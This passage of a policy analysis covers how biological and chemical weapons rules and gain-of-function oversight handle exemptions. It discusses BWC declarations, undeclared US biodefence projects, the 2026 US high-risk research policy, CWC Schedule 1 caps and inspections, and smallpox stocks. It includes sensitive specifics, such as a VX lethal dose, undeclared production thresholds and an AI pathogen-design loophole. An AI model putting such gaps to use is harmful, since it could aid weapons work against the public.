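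Participants disagreed most sharply about independent review. Many thought that checks by other agencies would cause delay and cost too much, and that colleagues would notice a violation anyway. Others replied that an agency reviewing its own projects has a conflict of interest, and suggested outside review only for the few projects that come close to a violation. The events of 2001 support the second group. Clear Vision had a legal review, and people noticed and objected, but the CIA's own lawyers decided the matter.

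### What states declare each year

Since 1987 members have exchanged yearly declarations called confidence-building measures. On the biological defence form, a state reports whether it has a national research programme and, if so, its aims, cost and funding sources, and how much of the work goes to contractors. For each main facility, the state gives the location, the size of the high-containment laboratories, the number of staff and the publication policy. It also describes the work done there, including the types of agents studied and any outdoor aerosol tests.

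Other states would learn a good deal from a state that answered all this honestly, but that state would not have to justify individual experiments or report how much of each agent it holds. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) records broad agreement that the declarations are not detailed enough to judge whether a state is complying.

Participation is rising from a low base. States submitted 106 declarations in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, five months after that year's deadline, 108 of the 189 members had submitted theirs and about four in ten had not. The BWC Implementation Support Unit expected the year's total to set another record. According to the Unit's web page *CBM Report Submissions*, the public can read a state's declaration on the UN's website only if that state agrees. Members last changed the forms in 2011, according to a United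 Nations briefing.

Before 2001 the United States was one of the more forthcoming members. Its data for 1998 covered 18 facilities, including a Battelle site in Ohio, with 1,063 full- and part-time staff and about $88 million in annual funding, according to an analysis cited by Zanders and colleagues. But American declarations left out Clear Vision, Bacchus and the Nevada plant. They also left out Jefferson, though the anthrax experiment was not yet due to appear because it had not received approval.

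Rosenberg suggests that the omission may have begun because officials assumed they had to declare only the Defense Department's official biodefence programme, while the CIA and other bodies had taken on similar work outside it. The declarations described the undisputed research at length but left out the projects that other countries would most have wanted to ask about. Readers could not tell that anything was missing, because a declaration can be detailed and accurate about the work it lists and still be incomplete.

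### The protocol that failed and the talks since

Members had spent more than six years trying to create a way to check compliance. The draft protocol of 2001 would have made declarations compulsory and set up an international organisation to visit declared sites. The organisation could have made up to 120 randomly chosen visits a year, with no more than seven in any one country. The protocol would also have allowed investigations of suspected violations. It was modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, which has its own inspectors.

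The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, along with any further negotiation on those lines. Some of its objections were practical. Biological weapons facilities can be small and look like any other laboratory, the country had perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites, and companies feared for their trade secrets. It also objected that declaring a defence programme in full would reveal weaknesses to an enemy, while letting states leave out sensitive work would allow a state with a weapons programme to hide it among the omissions. This is a real dilemma, and the United States was already leaving some sensitive work out of its own declarations.

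Rosenberg believes that the secret projects led the United States to reject the protocol. Two weeks before the rejection, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told a congressional subcommittee that several agencies did biological work whose purpose could look ambiguous, and that they had resisted monitoring to protect it. His testimony shows that the projects influenced the American position. They were probably not the only cause, since Washington had doubted for a decade that anyone could verify the treaty, and independent American analysts also found the draft weak.

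The protocol might not have exposed Bacchus. Random visits would have gone to declared sites, and a government willing to leave the Nevada plant out of a voluntary declaration might also have left it out of a compulsory one. But leaving it out would then have broken a binding rule, and the agency's lawyers would also have had to approve that breach.

At the review conference that followed in late 2001, the United States accused six countries of having biological weapons programmes. Iran, one of them, answered by pointing to the secret American projects. Two hours before the scheduled end, American delegates proposed abolishing the group that had negotiated the protocol, and the conference broke up without a final declaration.

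The treaty still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members created a working group to consider ways to strengthen it, including legally binding measures, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it missed that date. That December, the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not adopt a programme of work and dealt only with procedure. According to CBW Events, about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute, but decisions need consensus.

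The working group made some progress in August 2026, mainly on a body to review new science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). It then had five days of negotiation left before reporting to the next review conference in 2027. On declarations, the draft it discussed in 2025 proposed training the officials who fill in the forms, improving the website, and reviewing whether to change the questions on the forms.

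## What did the exceptions in gain-of-function policy let through?

The American plan to recreate a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain was secret defence work, but civilian scientists do similar experiments openly, mostly with public money. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new property or strengthens one it already has. Much of it is routine, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that viruses also gain abilities through natural mutation. The disputed experiments make a dangerous pathogen more dangerous, usually so that scientists can learn how it might evolve or whether a vaccine would still work against it.

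The US government has restricted these experiments several times since 2014, but until 2026 it always left a way for some to continue. The written exceptions were fairly narrow, but the people who wanted an experiment to go ahead usually also decided whether the rules covered it, which was a bigger gap. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for the most dangerous work and planned a new body with the power to check how researchers classify their own projects.

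### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The virus had killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, compared with one estimate of 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. People caught H5N1 mainly from birds and hardly ever from each other, but the experiments suggested that this could change.

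The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for the work. No American policy then required a special review before the government funded such experiments, so its biosecurity advisers considered them only after the teams had written their papers.

Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they chose to resume in January 2013, a month before the government released its new rules.

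### The pause of 2014

In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it thought were affected.

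The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that exceptions had let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. The ten projects outnumber the letters, perhaps because one letter could cover more than one project.

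The exceptions let through nearly half of the restricted projects, but there was a good explanation for the MERS ones. Ordinary mice don't catch the disease, so researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The adapted virus has gained a function, but it is not obviously more dangerous to people, so these exceptions seem to have corrected an overly broad definition. The influenza exceptions are harder to defend this way, because ferrets and mice can already catch many flu viruses.

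### Three reviews in four years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review system. A departmental committee would examine projects reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease, and that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful.

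The framework exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and vaccine development and production. For example, vaccine makers often alter a flu strain so it grows well in the factory, and a special review of every new strain would delay the yearly vaccine for little benefit. The definition also excluded unaltered viruses from nature.

By 2021 the committee had reviewed three projects, perhaps because few experiments met the definition, or perhaps because officials were reluctant to decide that one did. Outsiders can't tell which, because the department kept the committee's assessments private and never released how many proposals applicants withdrew after officials referred them for review. The Congressional Research Service adds that the department's website listing approved projects is no longer active, and that no other federal agency set up a review process, although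 the White House guidance was meant for all of them.

The committee could review only what a funding agency sent it. The agency had usually already judged the science worth funding, which gave it a reason to read the definition narrowly.

### Eight spike proteins and no outside review

One experiment shows how much depended on that first decision. In 2014 NIH began funding the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the work. Spike proteins help a virus attach to a cell, and researchers there inserted those of eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1. They found that the modified virus could infect human cells.

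Critics argue that the 2014 pause should have covered this work and that the committee should later have reviewed it. Defenders reply that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders about both the pause and the review, so the committee never saw the project.

In 2016, NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied. EcoHealth argued that it did not and offered to stop if the modified viruses grew much better than the original. NIH accepted the argument and made the offer a condition of the grant, setting the limit at roughly ten times the original virus's growth. In a later experiment, one of the modified viruses made mice with a human receptor sicker than WIV1 did. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that this result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had not reported it immediately, even though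 the grant required it to. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018.

NIH's decision may have been reasonable. The framework depended on what people expected before an experiment, and nobody knew then that the mice would get sicker. An outside committee might have reached the same conclusion. But NIH and the grant holder settled the question between themselves, and the grant holder helped write the condition that would show whether they had been wrong.

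The experiment became famous because of the argument over the origin of COVID-19, but whether NIH classified the WIV1 work correctly does not depend on how the pandemic began. The modified viruses were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source. In December 2024 the majority on a congressional subcommittee blamed a laboratory or research accident for the pandemic, while the minority considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible.

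### A policy replaced the day before it began

In May 2024, the Biden administration published stricter rules that divided research into two categories. Category 1 covered work with possible military or criminal uses, including research on any agent on the government's list of the most dangerous germs and toxins if the experiment could have certain harmful results. Both the institution and the funding agency had to oversee this work. Category 2 covered work on pathogens that experiments had made more likely to cause a pandemic, which also needed a review by the funding agency's parent department.

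The White House's 2024 rules would require special review for more studies than before, but they were narrower than a version proposed the previous year, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, gave the rules an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found them clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

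These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace them within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared to follow the 2024 policy. Trump also ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready.

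NIH stopped accepting applications for such research on 7 May. On 18 June, its *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would end or suspend existing projects. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its researchers one week, until 25 June, to submit a self-assessment if they thought their work might meet the definition, which the government was still rewriting.

The White House missed its own early September 2025 deadline for a replacement policy. Reason (2025) quoted a critic who saw no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Agencies had meanwhile suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. A suspension with no fixed end date can also last longer than intended, and in this case the delay held back researchers.

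### What the July 2026 policy bans

Earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens. The new *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) can apply to any microorganism or toxin that harms living things. It starts from what an experiment does and names seven outcomes. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the policy.

| Outcome | Example |
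|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | A flu strain that kills more of the animals it infects |
| Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine | An anthrax strain that defeats the standard vaccine |
| Making the agent resist drugs or preventive treatment, or evade detection | Tuberculosis bacteria that survive a common antibiotic |
| Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread | The ferret flu of 2011 |
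| Changing which species or tissues it can infect | A bat virus that becomes able to infect people |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it | A change that weakens a crop's resistance to a fungus |
| Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | The influenza virus of 1918 |

The first outcome includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear they could threaten all living things.

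Under the policy, research with an outcome on the list counts as dangerous only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. Making a harmless laboratory strain resistant to an antibiotic therefore does not qualify. But the policy also counts an "information hazard" as a possible consequence, so the knowledge gained from an experiment can matter as well as the organism.

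Federal agencies may not fund a project in the United States or abroad if it meets both conditions, whether it aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. The 2017 framework let a committee approve a dangerous experiment if it judged the benefits large enough, but the 2026 policy contains no procedure for approving one.

### The "potential" category

Projects that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, with serious consequences, may still receive funding after an outside review. Elsewhere, the policy defines research as having the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

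Whether the government bans a project or reviews it depends on the difference between a substantial risk and a non-trivial likelihood, but the policy gives no figure for either. If experts thought an experiment had a one in ten chance of making a virus spread better, they would disagree about whether that was substantial.

A single government panel, the "independent third-party review body", reviews these projects. Its members are officials and specialists in fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement. The panel must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The researcher and a committee at the researcher's institution first prepare an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. The panel should then make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, but the funding agency decides.

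The panel must make sure the project is not the banned kind. It can suggest changes to the experiment, such as using a weakened strain so that the dangerous outcome cannot occur. The institution's committee must then check at least once a year that the researcher is following the agreed plan.

The policy confusingly defines a risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" dangerous or potentially dangerous work, yet a researcher with an approved "potential" project has to carry it out under a risk mitigation plan. The drafters probably meant that the plan must remove the danger rather than justify accepting it, but a university lawyer could reasonably want that in writing.

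### Attestations and the power to audit them

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether a project is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither. The institution attests that this answer is correct, and a designated official there certifies that the application is truthful. The funding agency reviews the attestations for all proposals it is considering and must identify any dangerous work that the applicants missed.

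The panel "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations annually". This addresses the weakness in the 2017 framework more directly than anything else in the policy, because outsiders can examine projects that nobody has flagged. But 25% is a maximum, and "may" means that the panel could audit none. Almost all life-science projects will have negative attestations, so auditing a quarter of them could mean checking thousands of files a year. The panel will have to choose between auditing a few projects properly and skimming many, which will affect how many false answers it finds.

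Researchers must also keep checking, after the money arrives, whether their project has become the banned kind. If it may have, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Under this rule, researchers who got a result like the one in EcoHealth's mice could not wait for a progress report to disclose it, at least if they recognised what it meant.

A researcher or institution that files a false report, or fails to file a required one, can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years. New contracts and grants must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This brings compliance under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtained its money by deception. Private citizens can bring such cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of what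 is recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false would therefore have a strong reason to report it, which may deter more people than the audits do.

### Faster reviews and public reports

The head of a research agency can request a faster review if the likely benefits exceed the risks and the work is either "critical to national security" or necessary to respond to a declared health or farming emergency. The agency must first consult the president's science and national security advisers. The panel then has 30 days or less to review the work.

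Nothing in the text allows the panel to approve banned work through a faster review, but a hurried panel may accept a weak argument that a project is only potentially dangerous. An emergency requires a public declaration, but the policy does not define "critical to national security". Some of the officials who discussed biodefence reviews in 2008 thought that "critical" was nearly impossible to measure. The phrase could easily cover threat-assessment research like Jefferson, which the public would know least about.

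The panel must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out information that might harm national security, laboratory security, trade secrets or other intellectual property, or the privacy of individuals. Each omission is reasonable, but together they could remove most of what a reader would need to judge a particular decision, such as the name of the pathogen or what the researcher planned to do to it. The policy does not require the panel to state how many cases it has left out, although a count would reveal very little sensitive information. A count would also have let outsiders ask why the committee set up in 2017 had so little to do.

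### Private laboratories and medical countermeasures

The policy bans only federal funding, so a company that takes no federal money can still legally do many of the experiments the government won't fund. The policy "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar checks, and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal money. Some controls, including the programme that registers laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, apply to everyone. But the gap is still substantial. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

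Universities and companies that receive federal life-science funding must also tell their main funding agency once a year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous work they pay for from other sources. The agency passes these reports on to the White House but treats them as confidential business information where appropriate. A university could therefore accept a private donation for a banned experiment, report the work and carry on, and the public might never find out.

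The 2025 executive order asked for a strategy on privately funded research. The new policy leaves that strategy to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such work would require legislation. In September 2025, a committee sent the main bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), to the full chamber. The bill would create a board to vote on federal funding for high-risk projects, but it would not close the gap on privately funded research.

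The policy leaves it unclear whether work on medical countermeasures is exempt. Its opening section says it does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products and medical countermeasures", but a footnote to the definition of dangerous research says only that this benefit should be "weighed against" the possible harm. Suppose a company wants to know how soon a bacterium will become resistant to its new antibiotic. The usual test is to expose the bacterium to the drug and see whether resistant strains appear, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. The policy does not say whether this test is exempt as drug development or whether someone must first weigh its benefit against the possible harm. The 2017 framework was clearer on this, at least for vaccines.

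### Computational research

The policy also exempts purely computational research. Scientists may use federal money to build software and models, and to "design novel forms of biological agents", as long as the work involves no entity of concern (a country, institution or person on the government's forthcoming lists). If a funding proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory, the normal rules apply.

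A team could therefore use an AI model to design a virus that evades a vaccine and publish the design without needing a review, because no one on the team plans to grow it. A second, privately funded group could then make the virus without breaking the policy either.

There are good reasons for some exclusion of this kind. Computer modelling cannot infect a laboratory worker, and critics of gain-of-function research have recommended it as a safer substitute. A rule that treated modelling and laboratory work alike would remove the incentive to switch. It is also hard to say which of the thousands of biology models count as tools for designing a biological agent.

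The exclusion is still hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy. Researchers have to consider "informational" risks when they classify laboratory work, and the definition of serious consequences includes information hazards. A detailed design for a more dangerous virus is an information hazard whether it came from computer work or experiments on ferrets. The government has noticed the problem. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the group has no power to stop a project.

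### What is in force in December 2026

The policy formally replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 on the day it came out, but most of what was needed to implement it was to follow later. One section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 120.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the review panel | 18 October 2026 |
| Issue agency guidance and lists of entities of concern | 17 November 2026 (16 January 2027 for guidance under the longer deadline) |
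| Set up committees at research institutions and add the new terms to grants and contracts | 16 January 2027 |

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, uses the shorter deadline for guidance. All research that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Once the guidance and the panel are in place, NIH can lift the suspension and send the paused projects for review.

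By NIH's interpretation, the first two deadlines have passed, but it is unclear whether agencies met them. If they did not, the suspension that began in 2025 still applies and the panel has not yet audited any attestations. The ban on funding dangerous work does not depend on the panel.

### Does the policy block defence?

The American Society for Microbiology represents many of the scientists affected. Its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) supports strong oversight but argues that the new definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is ambiguous and the penalties are high. The society expects these problems to weaken the country's preparation for infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would prefer the government to spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down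 ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The society's statement names no project that the policy would harm, but the 2025 suspensions provide some examples. Scientists quoted by Huxiu object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so research on it is unlikely to start a pandemic. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. The MERS exceptions after 2014 are earlier evidence of the same problem, because officials stopped the work and then decided that public health needed it.

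This is good evidence that broad definitions interrupt useful research. It is weaker evidence about the 2026 policy, because officials suspended the tuberculosis projects under the executive order and the new panel may let them resume. Nobody has shown that any of the 40 projects would have produced a vaccine, so a lost year of research can't be counted as a lost vaccine.

The penalties could do more damage than the ban. A researcher who wrongly attests that a project is safe risks five years without federal money, and one who reports a possible danger faces months of paperwork. Researchers can avoid both by studying something else. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the policy is intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The policy's text offers little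 evidence of that intent, but it could plausibly have that effect anyway.

### Does self-classification empty the rule?

Critics of the research worry about the opposite failure. The Congressional Research Service warns that people could interpret a definition so that research continues outside a policy. The WIV1 experiment is the best-documented case where this may have happened, and the three reviews in four years suggest that it was not the only close call. This evidence is also limited, because nobody has published a systematic check of how often researchers or agencies misclassified projects. The panel's audits would be the first.

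The WIV1 experiment would probably need the panel's review now. Swapping spike proteins to see which ones can infect human cells could change which species a virus infects, so the project would be at least potentially dangerous. If the government's list of countries of concern includes China, federal agencies could not fund the work in Wuhan.

But EcoHealth would still have made the first decision. It could have argued, as the experiment's defenders did, that the new spikes would change nothing important because WIV1 already infected human cells. If its own institution and NIH had agreed, no one else would have reviewed the project unless it was selected for a random audit.

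Lipsitch, who gave the 2024 rules an A minus, told Reardon that the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". It could easily be both, because scientists cannot be sure what the definition covers. Cautious scientists may give up harmless projects, and confident ones may classify a risky project as safe. The guidance could reduce both problems by listing worked examples, such as a resistance test that needs no review and a spike-protein experiment that does.

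## Which exemptions have been held to their limits, and how?

The 2026 American policy on dangerous pathogens still lets researchers classify their own work first, but some older exemptions leave less to the judgment of the people who benefit from them. The chemical weapons treaty caps the amount a state may keep, and inspectors check compliance. The World Health Organization (WHO) restricts live smallpox virus to two laboratories. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled on whether Japan's whaling in the Antarctic was really for research.

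The chemical cap has held best, at least at the sites inspectors visit. The smallpox laboratories have followed most of their rules, but they still have the virus 27 years after the deadline for destroying it. Japan obeyed the court, started a smaller programme, and then left the whaling commission.

### One tonne of chemical agents per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of nerve agents such as sarin and VX and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Members had to destroy their chemical weapons, but they may make and keep Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For example, an army may need real nerve agent to test whether its gas masks work.

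The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the treaty's technical rules. Much like the landmine exemption, they let a state keep only the types and quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals it can justify for the permitted purposes. They also bar any state from holding more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time or acquiring more than one tonne in a year, and they limit where a state can make them.

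| Site | Permitted purposes | Most it can make in a year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | All four | Up to the national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

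The small-scale facility also has limits on its equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the plant, without relying on its records.

A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW, with diagrams and a list of equipment, at least 180 days before it opens. Every year the state forecasts what the facility will make and why, and afterwards reports what happened. For the small-scale facility, the report covers the amount of each chemical made, used, received and shipped, the purpose of each use, the largest amount stored at any time and the amount left at the end of the year. The OPCW can therefore check whether the figures add up. Other states cannot check Bangladesh's unchanging landmine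 reports in this way.

Most states submit these forecasts on time. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that planned Schedule 1 activities for 2026. All but three met the deadline of 2 October 2025, and the last, Belgium, was about five weeks late. When a shipment crosses a border, the sender and the recipient must both notify the OPCW, so the two reports can be compared. According to OPCW (2025), states declared 29 Schedule 1 transfers for 2023, and both sides had reported 28 of them. The records for less dangerous chemicals were much worse, with discrepancies in 567 of 807 larger transfers.

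### What the inspectors find

At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39%, compared with 3% of the ordinary chemical plants open to inspection. They spent an average of 21 inspector-days on each Schedule 1 visit and about eight on each visit to an ordinary plant. They inspected another 11 Schedule 1 facilities in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At that rate, inspectors would visit each facility about once every two and a half years.

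At the small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check that the state has declared its production correctly and stayed below a tonne. At the other declared facilities, they must also check that the quantities are consistent with the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use. It is odd that the facility that can make the most gets the narrower check, although the state must still be able to justify its quantities.

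The public record contains no case of a state exceeding the one-tonne limit at a declared facility. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections of all kinds and recorded no "uncertainties", its term for doubts about compliance that inspectors could not settle. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Most of the faults were probably clerical, but inspectors took samples for analysis in only six inspections, so they relied heavily on documents and what they could see.

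Between 1997 and 2023, states also withdrew only 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from their old arsenals for permitted purposes, or about 0.004% of more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category of weapons. By comparison, the landmines that states first set aside for training equalled about 2% of the mines they have destroyed. This comparison makes the chemical treaty look slightly better than it should, because a state can make fresh nerve agent in its small-scale facility but would rarely make new mines for training. Even so, the one-tonne limit seems to have prevented the inflated first declarations that states made under the landmine treaty.

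### Small laboratories and undeclared sites

A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare anything to the OPCW. This spares universities and hospitals a lot of paperwork, though national law may still require a licence, as it does in Britain. But roughly 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams contains thousands of lethal doses. The shellfish toxin that the CIA hid was saxitoxin, which is now on Schedule 1, and a research laboratory could make the same amount, 11 grams, today without declaring it.

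The drafters closed this gap for military work. A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes only at its small-scale facility or at one other declared site, so a defence laboratory cannot use the 100-gram allowance. Members also report on their defence programmes each year. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* records that Britain submitted its report for 2024 on 4 April 2025.

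Routine inspections can't find a site that a state hasn't declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared agents. Syria then amended its declaration 20 times, adding four research facilities and six chemical agents. In 2018, inspectors at a government research centre near Damascus detected a chemical from Schedule 2, the list of weapon ingredients with some legitimate uses. Six years later, Syria still hadn't explained its presence well enough for them to close the issue.

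Syria's new government has cooperated with the OPCW since President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Assad's government had hidden these weapons outside the research exemption, so a lower cap on the exemption would have made no difference.

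Any member of the chemical weapons treaty that suspects another of hiding a site can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block it. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports 4,891 industry inspections since 1997 and no requests for a challenge inspection, so the treaty's main power against hidden sites remains untested. Governments may hold back because they fear a diplomatic row, or an inspection that finds nothing and clears a guilty state. The treaty is still much stronger than the biological weapons treaty, which has neither kind of inspection.

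Russia is not among the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 plans for 2026. Britain blames Russian military intelligence for the 2018 attack in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Russia denies the accusation. After the attack, members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the treaty's lists since 1997. Until then, a laboratory could have made some of these agents for research without declaring them.

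The same problem arose with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists have made since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. They gave up on it as a painkiller because the useful dose was too close to a lethal one. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had used it to poison Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The treaty bans killing a person with any toxic chemical, but its tonne cap and declarations apply only to listed chemicals, and epibatidine was not on Schedule 1.

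### Tear gas and unpaid bills

The treaty also permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". This exemption does not cover Schedule 1 chemicals, but it sets no tonnage limit and requires no approved production site for the chemicals it covers. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared holding riot control agents, mainly tear gas. Armies may not use them as a method of warfare, but OPCW-designated laboratories have found the tear gas CS in several samples from battlefields in Ukraine. Police forces have a legitimate reason to hold CS, so finding it in a government's stores would not prove a violation.

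The words "law enforcement including" also suggest that states may use something stronger than tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to the anaesthetic fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Although members had a permanent organisation and met every year, they took until December 2021 to vote that the law enforcement exemption does not cover aerosols that act on the central nervous system.

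Inspections also depend on funding, so a state can weaken them by not paying its share, without breaking any of the limits they check. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 200 by 2024. The OPCW approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025), but in March 2026 its head warned that the 2026 plan might not be feasible. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

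### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

WHO limits which laboratories may hold smallpox virus, rather than how much they may hold. After WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the mid-1980s only two have had permission to keep the virus. According to WHO, these are today the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian research centre near Novosibirsk. VECTOR was once part of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, so permission to keep the virus does not show that a laboratory has no history of weapons work.

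WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research oversees all research with the live smallpox virus, inspections of the two laboratories that hold it, and the supply of its DNA to other scientists. WHO allows no other laboratory to hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. Under the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), research must benefit public health, and WHO's member states must have access to the resulting countermeasures. The committee reports publicly every year to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, so outsiders can learn far more about this research than about most biodefence work.

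The inspections cover the risks of escape (biosafety) and theft (biosecurity). They are valuable, but they can't establish whether either country needs the virus. They also may not have been regular enough. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, quotes a WHO summary in which Executive Board members asked WHO to ensure regular inspections.

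The committee may also be biased towards further research, because specialists in a dangerous virus may see more value in it than other people would. Its chair, David Ulaeto, works at Britain's defence science laboratory, according to WHO, though Britain does not hold the virus and a committee on smallpox needs people who understand it. In 2013–2014, every live-virus project that the scientific subcommittee approved was a request to extend an existing approval. Extensions can be reasonable, since drug development takes years, but if a committee mostly grants extensions, outsiders have less reason to expect the research to end.

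### The destruction date that kept moving

The two laboratories were supposed to destroy the virus in June 1999. The Assembly has considered the question many times since.

| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The laboratories should destroy the virus on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | They may keep it for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | They may keep it longer, with a new date to follow when the research allows agreement |
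| 2007 | WHO should carry out a major review of the research in 2010 |
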